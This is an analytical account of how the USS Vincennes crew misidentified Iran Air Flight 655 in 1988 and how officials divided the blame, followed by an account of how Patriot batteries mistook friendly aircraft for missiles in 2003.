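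Cox writes that this happened to the captain, Rogers, who asked about track 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the jet, which was coming down towards its carrier. The U.S. Department of Defense timeline does not include this exchange, but that is weak evidence against it, because the timeline depends on testimony for anything said on the internal circuits.

The best evidence for the theory comes from the data tapes, which show that at 0652Z one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor remembered a speed of 445 knots, and the talker on the civil frequency remembered 450. The ship's detailed report, sent that afternoon, also gave 445. The airliner's recorded speed never exceeded about 385 knots. Nothing else in the record explains the reported speeds as well.

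In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) compared the recorded altitudes, speeds and ranges with the remembered ones, using graphs, correlation and regression, and interviewed the captain, Rogers. She concluded that the comparison supported his account of a track-number problem and a second aircraft. She thought stress mattered less than the investigation had supposed, and that the main failure was that the crew did not tell two aircraft apart. She traced this to a lack of negative feedback, meaning checks that would have corrected a wrong picture. Regression on remembered figures cannot show whether a watchstander saw a figure before the launch or picked it up afterwards, and Rogers had an obvious interest in the answer.

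The investigators found that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time, and concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred. Their finding doesn't rule out the captain's theory, which requires only that one person used the airliner's old number after it had passed to another aircraft.

A stronger objection is that a watchstander who called up 4474 would have seen a range of 110 miles beside the altitude and speed, yet the witnesses remembered an aircraft at 15, 10 or 6 miles. They would have had to take the speed and altitude from one track and the range from another. That could happen if one man called out a speed and altitude and others attached them to the aircraft they were watching, but it would complicate the theory.

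The theory also fits poorly with the coordinator's account. He remembered the change of number and placed it when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he, more than anyone, should have known not to ask for 4474. The system also dropped that track 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so nobody could have been reading live figures from it from about 0653:45Z at the latest. According to the investigators, the false reports began at just that time.

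The reused number fits some memories of earlier moments better. The man tracking air contacts said the altitude began to fall between 25 and 20 miles, and the missile system supervisor, who operated the launch controls, remembered a fall at 20 miles. Both ranges are from the minute when the operator selected the jet. If either man heard the jet's figures read out, a false report of a descent could have spread in the room before the coordinator repeated it. There is no record of whether anyone read them aloud.

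Analysts could not recover what the captain, the tactical action officer or Golf Whiskey did at their consoles, so the data do not show whether any of them typed in 4474.

### A number without a trend

When an operator selected the right track, his small screen showed its altitude as a number among other details, but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, he had to check the altitude twice and remember the first number, or trust that someone else had done so.

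A watchstander who remembered the first altitude as too high could therefore mistake a correct second reading for a descent. Golf Whiskey remembered 9,800 feet at 38 to 40 miles, about twice the true altitude. If he believed that at the time, he would have seen the correct 9,200 feet at 22 miles as a slight descent. Anyone who thought the aircraft had been at 12,000 feet at 25 miles would have taken a correct 10,000 feet at 20 miles for a dive. But the mistaken early figures come from the hearings, and the men may have misremembered them only later.

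The investigators had a simpler suggestion for the coordinator. He was calling out range and altitude together, and he might have passed only the range, which others took for altitude, or swapped the two on his screen. They called this "entirely possible" and did not develop it, but his testimony fits it closely. He remembered the altitude as unchanged between 15 and 11 miles, at about 11,000 feet. After that he gave reports once a mile, and he put the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. According to Crist, he was reporting a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. Someone who reads the range in miles as thousands of feet will get exactly that rate:

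| Range called out | Altitude if taken as thousands of feet | Altitude on the tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 miles | 12,000 feet | 12,370 feet |
| 10 miles | 10,000 feet | 12,950 feet |
| 8 miles | 8,000 feet | 13,500 feet |

At 12 miles the range and altitude figures were nearly the same, so swapping them would have caused no visible jump. After that, the range kept falling while the altitude kept rising. The swap also explains why the error appeared so late, which scenario fulfilment does not. It needs no special psychological cause, though a crew expecting an attack would have been less likely to question the error.

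This explanation doesn't account for the speeds or for the specific 7,800 feet that several men remembered. If the coordinator passed only ranges, it is also unclear why he himself remembered a falling altitude. The other version, in which he misread his own screen, would explain that memory.

### How many witnesses were there?

Crowe noted that three other watchstanders supported the coordinator's belief in a descent, but said it was not clear that they had reached it independently. Independent reports would be much stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a man is four times as likely to report a descent if the aircraft is descending as if it is climbing. Four independent reports would multiply the odds of a descent by 256, but if three of the men were repeating the first, the odds should rise only fourfold.

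At least one account was certainly second-hand. The radar system controller's console had no altitude read-out, but he remembered hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet when it was 12 miles away. An officer writing up the ship's reports also remembered hearing of a descent. According to the man tracking air contacts, the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator both said aloud that the altitude was falling. If he heard them, his belief may have come partly from theirs, or theirs from his.

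The way the crew talked on the circuits made this worse. Operators knew the standard procedure for calling a specific station but did not always use it. The man tracking air contacts said he had announced on another circuit, net 12, that the contact was decreasing, without giving its track number. The talker on the civil frequency did not recall hearing any such report there. Anyone who did hear it could not tell which aircraft it referred to, or whether the speaker had just read a screen or was repeating what he had heard.

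The figure of 7,800 feet probably spread differently. The airliner passed through that altitude only after the missiles had broken it up. The tapes show it falling through 8,300 feet at 0655:14Z and 6,500 feet ten seconds later, so it crossed 7,800 feet about half a minute after impact. The investigators concluded that this was the reading the air controller supervisor remembered as 7,800 feet at 6 miles. He had read the screen correctly but mistakenly placed the reading before the shot. Another crewman remembered hearing the figure only after the missiles had been launched.

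The ship's report that afternoon stated that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots. Men who saw or heard those figures and discussed the events with one another could have remembered the same number at the hearings a week or more later. Their agreement would then be evidence of a common source, as with the wrong Mode III code in the last section.

A reading taken after impact explains much of the testimony, but it cannot explain what Golf Whiskey told the captain before the launch. The civil talker's memory is also harder to place after impact, because he tied it to a warning the *Sides* sent when the airliner was more than 15 miles away. However, he was starting another warning when the missiles were launched, and may have confused the two moments.

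### Why Golf Whiskey did not check

Golf Whiskey had the aircraft's altitude on the console directly in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown it increasing. Golf Whiskey explained in testimony that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the men reporting, thought them reliable and said he had a split second to make a recommendation. He had believed for several minutes that the aircraft was a fighter, so a report that it was diving gave him no reason to be surprised.

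He may have looked earlier. He never recalled seeing an altitude above 11,000 feet, which the airliner passed at about 0653Z. If he remembered correctly, he last checked the altitude roughly a minute before the key turned. There is no record from his console, so both his recollection and Crist's statement that he made no attempt to confirm the reports depend on testimony.

The anti-air warfare coordinator below him should have been a second check, but in the last two minutes he was struggling with the launch procedure. The missile system supervisor pressed the button requesting a fire-control radar more than twenty times without effect, because the coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The system kept prompting the coordinator to select a weapon, and he kept pressing the wrong key. He found the right one three seconds after the captain gave the order to fire.

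Rogers was relying on both of them. He had kept his own display on the gunboats, which he thought were the more immediate danger, and got the air picture from Golf Whiskey's reports.

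## How was blame divided for Iran Air 655?

Four American officials reviewed the shootdown. Fogarty signed his report on 28 July 1988, and Crist endorsed it with changes on 5 August, as did Crowe on 18 August. Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, approved the result on 19 August. All four accepted that the crew had misidentified an airliner and misreported its altitude. They differed over whether those errors had caused the shootdown and whether anyone deserved punishment.

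Whether an error affected the outcome and whether someone deserves blame for it are separate questions. An error can be decisive but excusable, if a competent person under the same pressure would have made it, or careless but inconsequential. Fogarty thought the errors might well have mattered but excused them, while Crist thought one of them might have been "pivotal" and censured an officer for it. Crowe and Carlucci concluded that the errors neither affected the outcome nor deserved blame.

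### Stress, training and the watch

Fogarty excused the crew mainly because of stress. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, he wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Task fixation means concentrating so hard on one job that a person neglects others. The "unconscious distortion" was the scenario fulfilment the medical team had proposed. He concluded that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly to the information his crew gave him, and credited him with holding fire until the aircraft was well inside 15 miles. He recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone in the Navy.

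Fogarty was more critical of how the crew worked. He called the air-defence watch experienced and qualified except for the anti-air warfare coordinator, and he asked Rogers to strengthen that position and to stop using Golf Whiskey as a radio talker. He also judged the ship adequately trained for the Gulf, yet he asked the Navy for new training in telling airliners from attackers, such as live missile exercises with target drones that flew like airliners and sent airliners' codes. Both opinions can be right only if the Navy's standard of training was too low for the Gulf. Fogarty came close to saying so when he wrote that the Navy had designed its tools for separating friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the crew had practised against a hostile aircraft approaching among airliners, but most of them were young and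 had no combat experience.

Some of Fogarty's other proposals would have moved the burden to the airlines. He wanted Washington to tell Iran that US forces would presume an airliner harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. A short flight like Iran Air 655, which had reached only about half that height, would have had to finish climbing over land before crossing the water. He wanted no change to the rules of engagement.

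### The censure of Golf Whiskey

Crist rejected the recommendation against discipline. He wrote that Golf Whiskey's performance "leaves room for question", because Rogers had relied on this officer more than anyone else to judge the air threat. Golf Whiskey had passed on the report of a dive without checking it, and Crist thought the shouting on the circuit should have made him more careful. He issued a non-punitive letter of censure, a private criticism that stays out of an officer's record.

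One objection to the censure was that Golf Whiskey had been doing several jobs at once, under an arrangement Rogers had made. Crist accepted that this arrangement had removed a check on mistakes. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer, who had served aboard for five years, into the Golf Whiskey role, and the man who replaced him as anti-air warfare coordinator had qualified only through on-the-job training. But Crist thought Rogers could not have foreseen the consequence, because the ship's earlier drills had gone well. That seems generous. Rogers might not have predicted how badly the coordinator would cope, but he knew he was putting an inexperienced officer in a post meant to catch other people's mistakes.

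Crist was also the only one of the four to take action over the airliner's first label. In the fuller text of his endorsement to the U.S. Department of Defense report, he ordered a correction to the guidance that labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", a rule Fogarty had not recommended changing. Crist also addressed the test for identifying an aircraft as commercial, but censors removed most of that passage before release.

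### Were the errors critical?

Crowe reviewed the errors and found none of them critical. The Mode II report didn't matter much, he wrote, because an attacker might send a civil code or none at all. Being inside an air corridor proved little in the Gulf. He called the altitude reports "by far the most puzzling mistake", but he doubted that a correct altitude would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship. He thought the F-14 label had made no difference either.

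Instead of errors, he listed six problems that Rogers could not control: the gunboats, the aircraft's departure from a military airfield, its course towards the ship, its lack of identifying emissions, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. On evidence that would have cleared the aircraft, he wrote that "the proof never came".

This argument is weakened by the fact that the ship's computers held some of the contrary evidence, including a steady climb and a Mode III code. Neither was proof, but Fogarty had called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft was not hostile, and Crist thought the false report of a dive might have been the deciding factor. At the press briefing where he and Carlucci released the findings, Crowe answered that Rogers already had permission to fire when the report of a descent reached him. But permission did not oblige Rogers to fire,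 and he had already held back once, at 20 miles.

Crowe was also reviewing a report that contradicted him. On the day of the shootdown he had told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its air corridor, with electronic signs that it was an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, and all of them were wrong. Time gave Crowe's figures as 520 miles per hour (about 450 knots) and 7,500 feet. Both are close to the figures the *Vincennes* had reported to its superiors that afternoon, so he was probably repeating them. The contradiction does not make his later reasoning wrong, but a reviewer from outside the chain of command would have had no earlier statement to defend.

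Carlucci combined the questions of cause and fault. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he told the press that what mattered was whether the mistakes "were critical and whether they were due to culpability or negligence", and that they were not. He saw "a sense of inexorability" in how events had unfolded.

Crowe had asked Carlucci to cancel the letter to Golf Whiskey because he did not think the officer was culpable, and because he thought a private letter could not stay private after so much publicity. The second reason would apply even to an officer who deserved the letter. Carlucci ordered the withdrawal and gave publicity as his reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The newspaper also reported that the decision to take no action surprised many naval officers. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services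 Committee, was not persuaded that combat stress made the case exceptional. In his view, the Navy's job was to make quick decisions under stress with people who had little practical experience.

### Did Aegis fail?

Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed", and the data tapes support that claim for its sensors and computers. When parts of Fogarty's findings leaked in early August, *Time* reported speculation in Washington that the Navy was blaming its sailors to protect the system its carrier groups depended on. The magazine quoted a congressional aide to that effect but offered no direct evidence.

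The technical analysis was not independent of the Navy. The experts who explained the tapes to Fogarty came from the Naval Surface Warfare Center, led by the head of its Aegis programme office, and from the Navy command responsible for the equipment. But the airliner's transponder and the crew of USS *Sides* also support their main finding, that the airliner was climbing steadily.

Fogarty found that no maintenance or equipment fault had contributed to the shootdown, but he asked for changes to two pieces of equipment that had worked as designed. He wanted the transponder range gate to follow the selected track automatically and the large screen to show altitude. Crowe and Carlucci had watched a partial reconstruction at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island, Virginia, and to their "inexperienced eyes" the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe went further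 than Fogarty and wanted the large screen to mark a contact as ascending or descending, so that the senior officers would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays.

His two judgements are compatible only because by "the system" he meant the machinery. If the system also includes the displays and operators, it did not perform as designed on 3 July, because it was meant to give the captain a correct picture and did not. Rochlin (1990) took this wider view in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, presenting the case as a failure of control in complex, large-scale military systems.

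Rogers's explanation, the reused track number, also puts part of the blame on the equipment. If someone did call up the wrong aircraft, the fault lay partly with a data link that gave one aircraft's old number to another within a few minutes. Dotterway had concluded that the records supported Rogers, and *The Vicennes* [sic] *incident*, a later Naval Postgraduate School paper, examined the same possibility with the unclassified data. However, the timing of the false reports fits this theory poorly, as shown in the previous section.

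### Iran, the airline and the warnings

Crowe held Iran principally responsible. He wrote that its gunboats had started the surface battle and that its authorities had then let an airliner take off from a joint civil and military airfield into it. He called the pilot's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the warnings "significantly negligent". The United States had published a notice in September 1987 telling aircraft in the Gulf to be ready to identify themselves, but few airlines had changed their routes.

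Fogarty had blamed the pilot less. He thought the airline crew were probably too busy after take-off to listen to the distress frequency, and he criticised the vague wording of the warnings. Iran is also less to blame for not holding the flight on the ground than it may seem. The American ships opened fire only about four minutes before the airliner took off, so news from the boats would have had to reach the civil control tower in that time. Crowe himself thought nobody had told the pilot about the fighting. When a reporter asked whether the controllers could have known of it, Carlucci replied that communication between the Iranian military and the airport was not the Pentagon's job.

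The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, held its own inquiry at Iran's request. Fogarty had no flight recorder, wreckage or other evidence that Iran was best placed to supply, whereas ICAO thanked all parties for their cooperation. The agency's five experts counted eleven radio challenges, according to UPI (1988). Seven were on the military frequency, which the airliner had no equipment to receive. The other four, three from the *Vincennes* and one from the *Sides*, were on the civil distress frequency, and nobody answered. Iran Air had instructed its crews to monitor that frequency at all times in the Gulf, so the experts concluded that the pilots either were not listening early in the flight or did not realise that the ships were addressing them.

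The second explanation is plausible. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the Navy told ICAO that only one transmission was clear enough that no other aircraft could have thought it was the one being addressed. The *Sides* sent it 40 seconds before the missiles left the *Vincennes*, and only about 23 seconds before Rogers turned the firing key. Even a pilot who heard and understood it at once would have had little time to reply, and the reply would still have had to reach Rogers through his crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported that ICAO also found the *Vincennes* could not listen to the airliner's conversation with air traffic control, which might have identified it.

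In its statement of cause, ICAO found only that the crew had perceived the airliner as a hostile military aircraft and destroyed it, and assigned no fault. The Aviation Safety Network reproduces the statement in *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*. ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) lists what Iran's delegation asked of the ICAO Council in December 1988, including condemnation of the United States, recognition of an international crime, and compensation. In its resolution of 17 March 1989, the Council deplored an "accidental destruction" that followed from "events and errors in identification". It repeated its general policy of condemning the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight but did not condemn the United States.

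### Who started the gunfight?

Crowe's case against Iran depended on his claim that the Iranians had started the surface battle. Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, challenged this in the magazine *Proceedings* in September 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he wrote that officers in the Gulf had nicknamed the *Vincennes* "Robo Cruiser" and that her crew wanted a chance to show what Aegis could do. He thought the *Vincennes* had started the battle in response to what may have been warning shots at her helicopter. Cox repeated the nickname in the Navy's own history and attributed it partly to how aggressively Rogers handled the ship, though he may have been drawing on Carlson.

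The Naval Institute's case study gives an earlier example. On 2 June 1988 an Iranian frigate lawfully stopped a merchant ship to search it. Rogers took tactical control of the *Sides* and ordered her to move in behind the Iranian ship. Robert Hattan, then captain of the *Sides*, protested that this would inflame the situation, and headquarters in Bahrain released the *Sides* and told the *Vincennes* to back off and watch. In his book *Storm Center*, Rogers dated the incident to 14 June and presented himself as the cautious party. He later conceded the date was wrong.

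In July 1992 *Newsweek* ran a cover story on the shootdown, ABC's *Nightline* broadcast a programme about it, and Crowe, by then retired, testified to the House Armed Services Committee. The question of where the *Vincennes* had been, and why, became public. The case study reconstructs the minutes before take-off from the ship's data and video recordings, with times that convert to Greenwich as follows:

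| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0639Z | Rogers asks permission to fire on gunboats that he describes as closing on the two American ships |
| About 0640Z | The *Vincennes* and the *Elmer Montgomery* enter Iranian territorial waters |
| 0641Z | Rogers receives permission to fire |
| 0642Z | The gunboats turn towards the *Vincennes* |
| About 0643Z | The *Vincennes* opens fire |
| 0647Z | Flight 655 takes off |

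In his 1988 endorsement, Crowe wrote that two boats turned towards the American ships, the captains took this as hostile intent, and the ships then fired with permission. If the boats turned only at 0642Z, Rogers already had permission to fire when they turned. That time comes from Crowe's 1992 testimony, and according to the case study he may have misremembered it. The unclassified version of Fogarty's report does not mention the entry into Iranian waters. The video also shows the crew of one gunboat relaxing on deck as the cruiser passes.

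The earlier shots at the cruiser's helicopter are better established, but its pilot admitted under oath that he had flown within two or three miles of the boats, despite orders to stay four miles away. He later denied in a published letter that he had flown that close.

Rogers said he headed north because he wanted to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles and because he lost radio contact with it beyond 15 miles. Both reasons could be true, but the helicopter could fly away at three times the ship's speed, and Carlson said everyone already knew it was safe when Rogers asked to fire on the boats.

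This weakens the defence that Fogarty and Crowe offered, though it doesn't explain why the crew misread the airliner. The gunfire, the ship's violent turn and Rogers's divided attention all came from a battle he had done much to bring about. The argument also applies to his superiors. Cox writes that the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Carlisle Trost, had objected to sending an Aegis cruiser into the Gulf, and that the Secretary of Defense approved the orders anyway. In his endorsement, Crowe defended the deployment as the best answer to Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles. The two most senior reviewers therefore had reason to take the ship's presence there for granted.

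Rogers defended firing on the airliner by citing lack of time and bad information. In *Storm Center* he wrote that he asked again about the transponder code just before firing, and that his crew reaffirmed it as Iranian military. If his account is right, somebody gave him a false answer at the last moment, but no recording exists to check his account.

Carlson also blamed himself. He said he should have pushed for a second look at the transponder reply, and that he might have warned Rogers if his own men had told him they had identified a commercial flight. He told the investigators that the ships had enough information between them to prevent the shootdown, and complained that the investigators "walked away from that". The official verdicts concentrated on one ship's crew and did not address his point.

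### Compensation and the settlement

The Reagan administration offered compensation to the victims' families in 1988 as an act of compassion, without accepting blame, and met resistance in Congress. In ADST's oral-history collection *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), John Buche, a US diplomat who worked on the ICAO side of the case, says the government was in "full damage-control mode".

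Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. In its Memorial, or written case, it argued that the missiles had destroyed the aircraft in Iranian airspace, over Iranian waters. ICAO told the court in 1992 that its Council had not handled Iran's complaint under the procedure for disputes between states. The governing treaty allowed appeals to the court only from decisions made under that procedure. The two governments settled in February 1996, before any judgment, so no court divided the blame. The United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the Iranian victims and did not admit legal liability.

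### The verdicts compared

The weights below are interpretations based on what each party wrote or said and what it wanted to change. "Command" covers decisions by Rogers, his senior officers and their superiors.

| Who | Interface | Training and watch organisation | Command | Expectancy and stress | Iran's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogarty | Moderate: fix the range gate, show altitude on the large screen | Moderate: one weak post, more practice with airliners | Light: Rogers acted correctly | Heavy | Moderate: shared responsibility |
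| Crist | Light: the console showed the climb | Moderate: inexperienced coordinator | Heavy for Golf Whiskey, none for Rogers | Heavy | Light |
| Crowe | Moderate: redesign the displays, though Aegis worked | Light | None | Light: no error was critical | Heavy: principal responsibility |
| Carlucci | Light: planned display changes | Light | None | Moderate | Heavy |
| ICAO | Light: the ship could not hear air traffic control | None | None assigned | Light: the crew perceived a hostile aircraft | Light: the pilots may not have been listening |
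| Carlson | None | Light: his own men did not report to him | Heavy, including his own silence | Light: a crew eager to prove Aegis | Light |
| Rogers | Heavy: the reused track number | None | None | Light: shortage of time | Moderate: the gunboats |
| U.S. Naval Institute | Light | None | Heavy: the pursuit into Iranian waters | Light | Light: the boats did not start the battle |

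## How did Patriot batteries come to treat two friendly aircraft as missiles?

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft returning from missions over Iraq. The software had mislabelled both aircraft, and the crews believed they were missiles. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, the computers tracked Flight 655 correctly and the crew mislabelled it.

The main public sources are much shorter than the 1988 report. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force (RAF) Board of Inquiry, which shared evidence with parallel US Army investigations. The main source for the F/A-18 is a summary by US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war. Journalists quoted it in December 2004, and Hawley's later account partly contradicts it.

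### How a descending Tornado matched a missile

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at 2348 GMT on 22 March. It was already 23 March in Kuwait, so sources give either date. Air traffic control had cleared the aircraft to land, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet.

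The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missile attack, and its crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Patriot's software had assigned that label using stored criteria, which cover how a track flies and whether it answers IFF queries. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Board found them "very broad". An anti-radiation missile descends from an aircraft towards the radar it is homing on, and an aircraft descending to an airfield near a radar can briefly follow a similar path. ZG710 met the criteria as it began its descent.

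Broad criteria are less likely to miss a missile of an unexpected type, but more aircraft will fit them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

Operators were poorly placed to judge how loosely the aircraft matched the missile criteria. In the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper on lessons from the war, air-defence staff described soldiers' knowledge of Patriot's initialization data as "minimal". Crews load these settings before operating the system, and they affect how it fights. The paper does not say whether the settings included the missile criteria.

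The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group that promotes missile defence, writes that ZG710's descent was much steeper than a normal landing and that the track would have reached the radar within seconds. The Board found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A steep descent could still have followed wartime procedure, but the time estimates conflict. The Board is the better source because it had the accident data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. Its findings also count against an early report, in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft re-entering Kuwait.

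### The unanswered query

The crew queried the track's transponder, more than once according to The Cove, and got no reply. The silence added very little support for the symbol, because the software had already used the missing reply to classify the track, but the crew could easily have taken it as further evidence. The Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. A failed transponder cannot reply however often a crew queries it, so an operator who weighed the symbol and two unanswered queries as separate pieces of evidence would have counted the same fault three times.

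Nobody had noticed a fault in the Tornado's IFF. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start, a British air-defence unit that regularly queried departing aircraft reported no problem, and the navigator checked the IFF switches at the right times. But the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Procedures existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

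Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the software would not have classified an aircraft as a missile for failing to reply unless its flight profile also matched a missile's. Missing replies were also fairly common, so they were weak evidence that a track was hostile. Government Executive described an Army briefing that rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". Exercises in the region had left too many aircraft without a positive identification, and some transponders had jammed because they received so many queries.

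The battery could also have used Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes. The Board thought that the lack of voice and data links to battalion headquarters might have made the codes harder to get. Mode 1 might not have saved the Tornado, because if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have replied in that mode either. The Board still judged that the missing codes had made the accident more likely, which would be right if the fault affected only Mode 4.

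### The minute before the launch

Information available outside the battery could have corrected the missile classification. Air traffic control knew about ZG710, and the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder, according to The Cove. But the battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a nearby battery that had voice and data links. The Board thought a better view of the wider operation would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as friendly, even without a working IFF.

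With a wider view, someone might also have asked where the missile had come from, since an anti-radiation missile needs an aircraft to launch it. If the crew had known of no Iraqi aircraft within reach, they would have had some reason to doubt the symbol, though radars can miss low-flying aircraft.

The software's missile label also made the number of friendly aircraft nearby seem irrelevant. Coalition air forces flew more than 41,000 sorties during the war, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Iraqi jets never counterattacked, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile…*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. An unidentified aircraft descending towards a coalition base was therefore almost certain to be friendly. The crew could not have been so sure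 in the first days of the war, but they would have had good reason to suspect it.

The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats, with less attention to false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. The crew fired in self-defence. On the Board's account, the software classified the aircraft as a missile, but the crew made the decision to launch.

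The Board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. A missile homing on a radar keeps flying toward it, whereas an aircraft coming in to land has to level off and line up with a runway. Waiting was therefore one of the best ways to tell them apart, but if the track had been a missile, waiting could have left the crew unable to stop it.

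The Cove gives a longer time of three minutes between the aircraft's classification and its destruction. The one-minute figure could cover only the decision, with the launch and the missile's flight taking up the rest. But the Tornado met the criteria only as it began to descend, and the Board found that it had just begun to descend when the missile struck, so three minutes seems unlikely. If the longer figure is correct, the software kept the wrong label for most of that time, and the crew might have had to wait longer for a correction than the Board's summary suggests.

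### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

Two days later, on 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Register (2004) reports that the pilot had received a warning that a radar was targeting him and assumed it was an enemy's. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, remembered that everyone there thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them.

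The cockpit warning correctly indicated that a radar had locked on to the F-16, but the pilot himself classified the radar as enemy. The battery may have made its own mistake first. Government Executive reported, without naming a source, that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that it had wrongly identified the F-16 as an enemy.

The pilot could have asked whose radar it was. Trench Art reports that other pilots in his position had made frantic calls to airborne control aircraft to get a Patriot battery to break its lock. One F-16 pilot complained that Patriots were locking on to his colleagues "on a regular basis". A pilot who knew this should have considered that the radar might be American, but a missile might already have been on its way while he checked.

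### Missiles that did not exist

In an interview quoted in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Riggs also recalled that Patriot crews saw "spurious targets" on their screens, which the system identified as incoming tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range kind that Iraq was firing. Some of these targets did not exist, and others were friendly US aircraft. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a post about his later reporting, reports hundreds of ghost tracks before and during the invasion. Soldiers had only malfunctioning mobile phones to check with other batteries whether a track was real.

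Interference between friendly systems is one likely cause. According to a report on the war summarised by the Arms Control Association, so much electronic equipment was in use that signals interfered with one another and confused radars and radios, which could have contributed to the interception of a US fighter.

There had been warnings in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides involving Patriot's automatic mode and problems identifying tracks. In a U.S. Department of Defense account of false alarms in that war, one service member recalled that a radar had mistaken returning B-52 bombers for Iraqi Scud missiles. False alarms became less frequent after the first eight days, possibly because people judged the signals better or changed their procedures. In 2003, batteries had less chance to learn from one another because, according to the U.S. Army information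 paper, sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not shared what they knew about anomalies.

If ghost tracks were as common as Riggs reported, a missile symbol on its own was weak evidence of a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Iraq fired 17 missiles at Kuwait. If Patriot radars had shown even 200 ghosts as well, fewer than one in ten missile tracks would have been real. This comparison is rough, because some ghosts appeared before the invasion and several radars could have shown the same missile.

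Crews must have dismissed nearly all the ghosts, since Hawley counts only eleven engagements in the war, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army's count of nine Iraqi missiles engaged and destroyed accounts for the other nine. An obvious way to check a doubtful track was to ask whether another radar had detected the same object, but on 2 April this check gave the wrong answer.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

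Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala in central Iraq. An early CBS News report, *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*, said he was on a bombing run, but Central Command later found that both jets were returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The Patriot batteries below were defending the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced north towards Baghdad.

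The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the sequence in Central Command's summary. One battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and reported it to the Information Coordination Center, the battalion's command post. The command post then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile, and its operators concluded that it was aimed at them and the unit they were defending. The operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

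The two batteries' reports were less independent than they seemed, because both batteries used Patriot radars and, presumably, similar classification software. Whatever misled one could also mislead the other. The command post was also relying at least partly on the first battery's report. A different kind of sensor, or the controllers who knew where the two F/A-18s were, would have provided a better check.

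The crews were also better prepared to see missiles than aircraft. According to the Army briefing that Government Executive described, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

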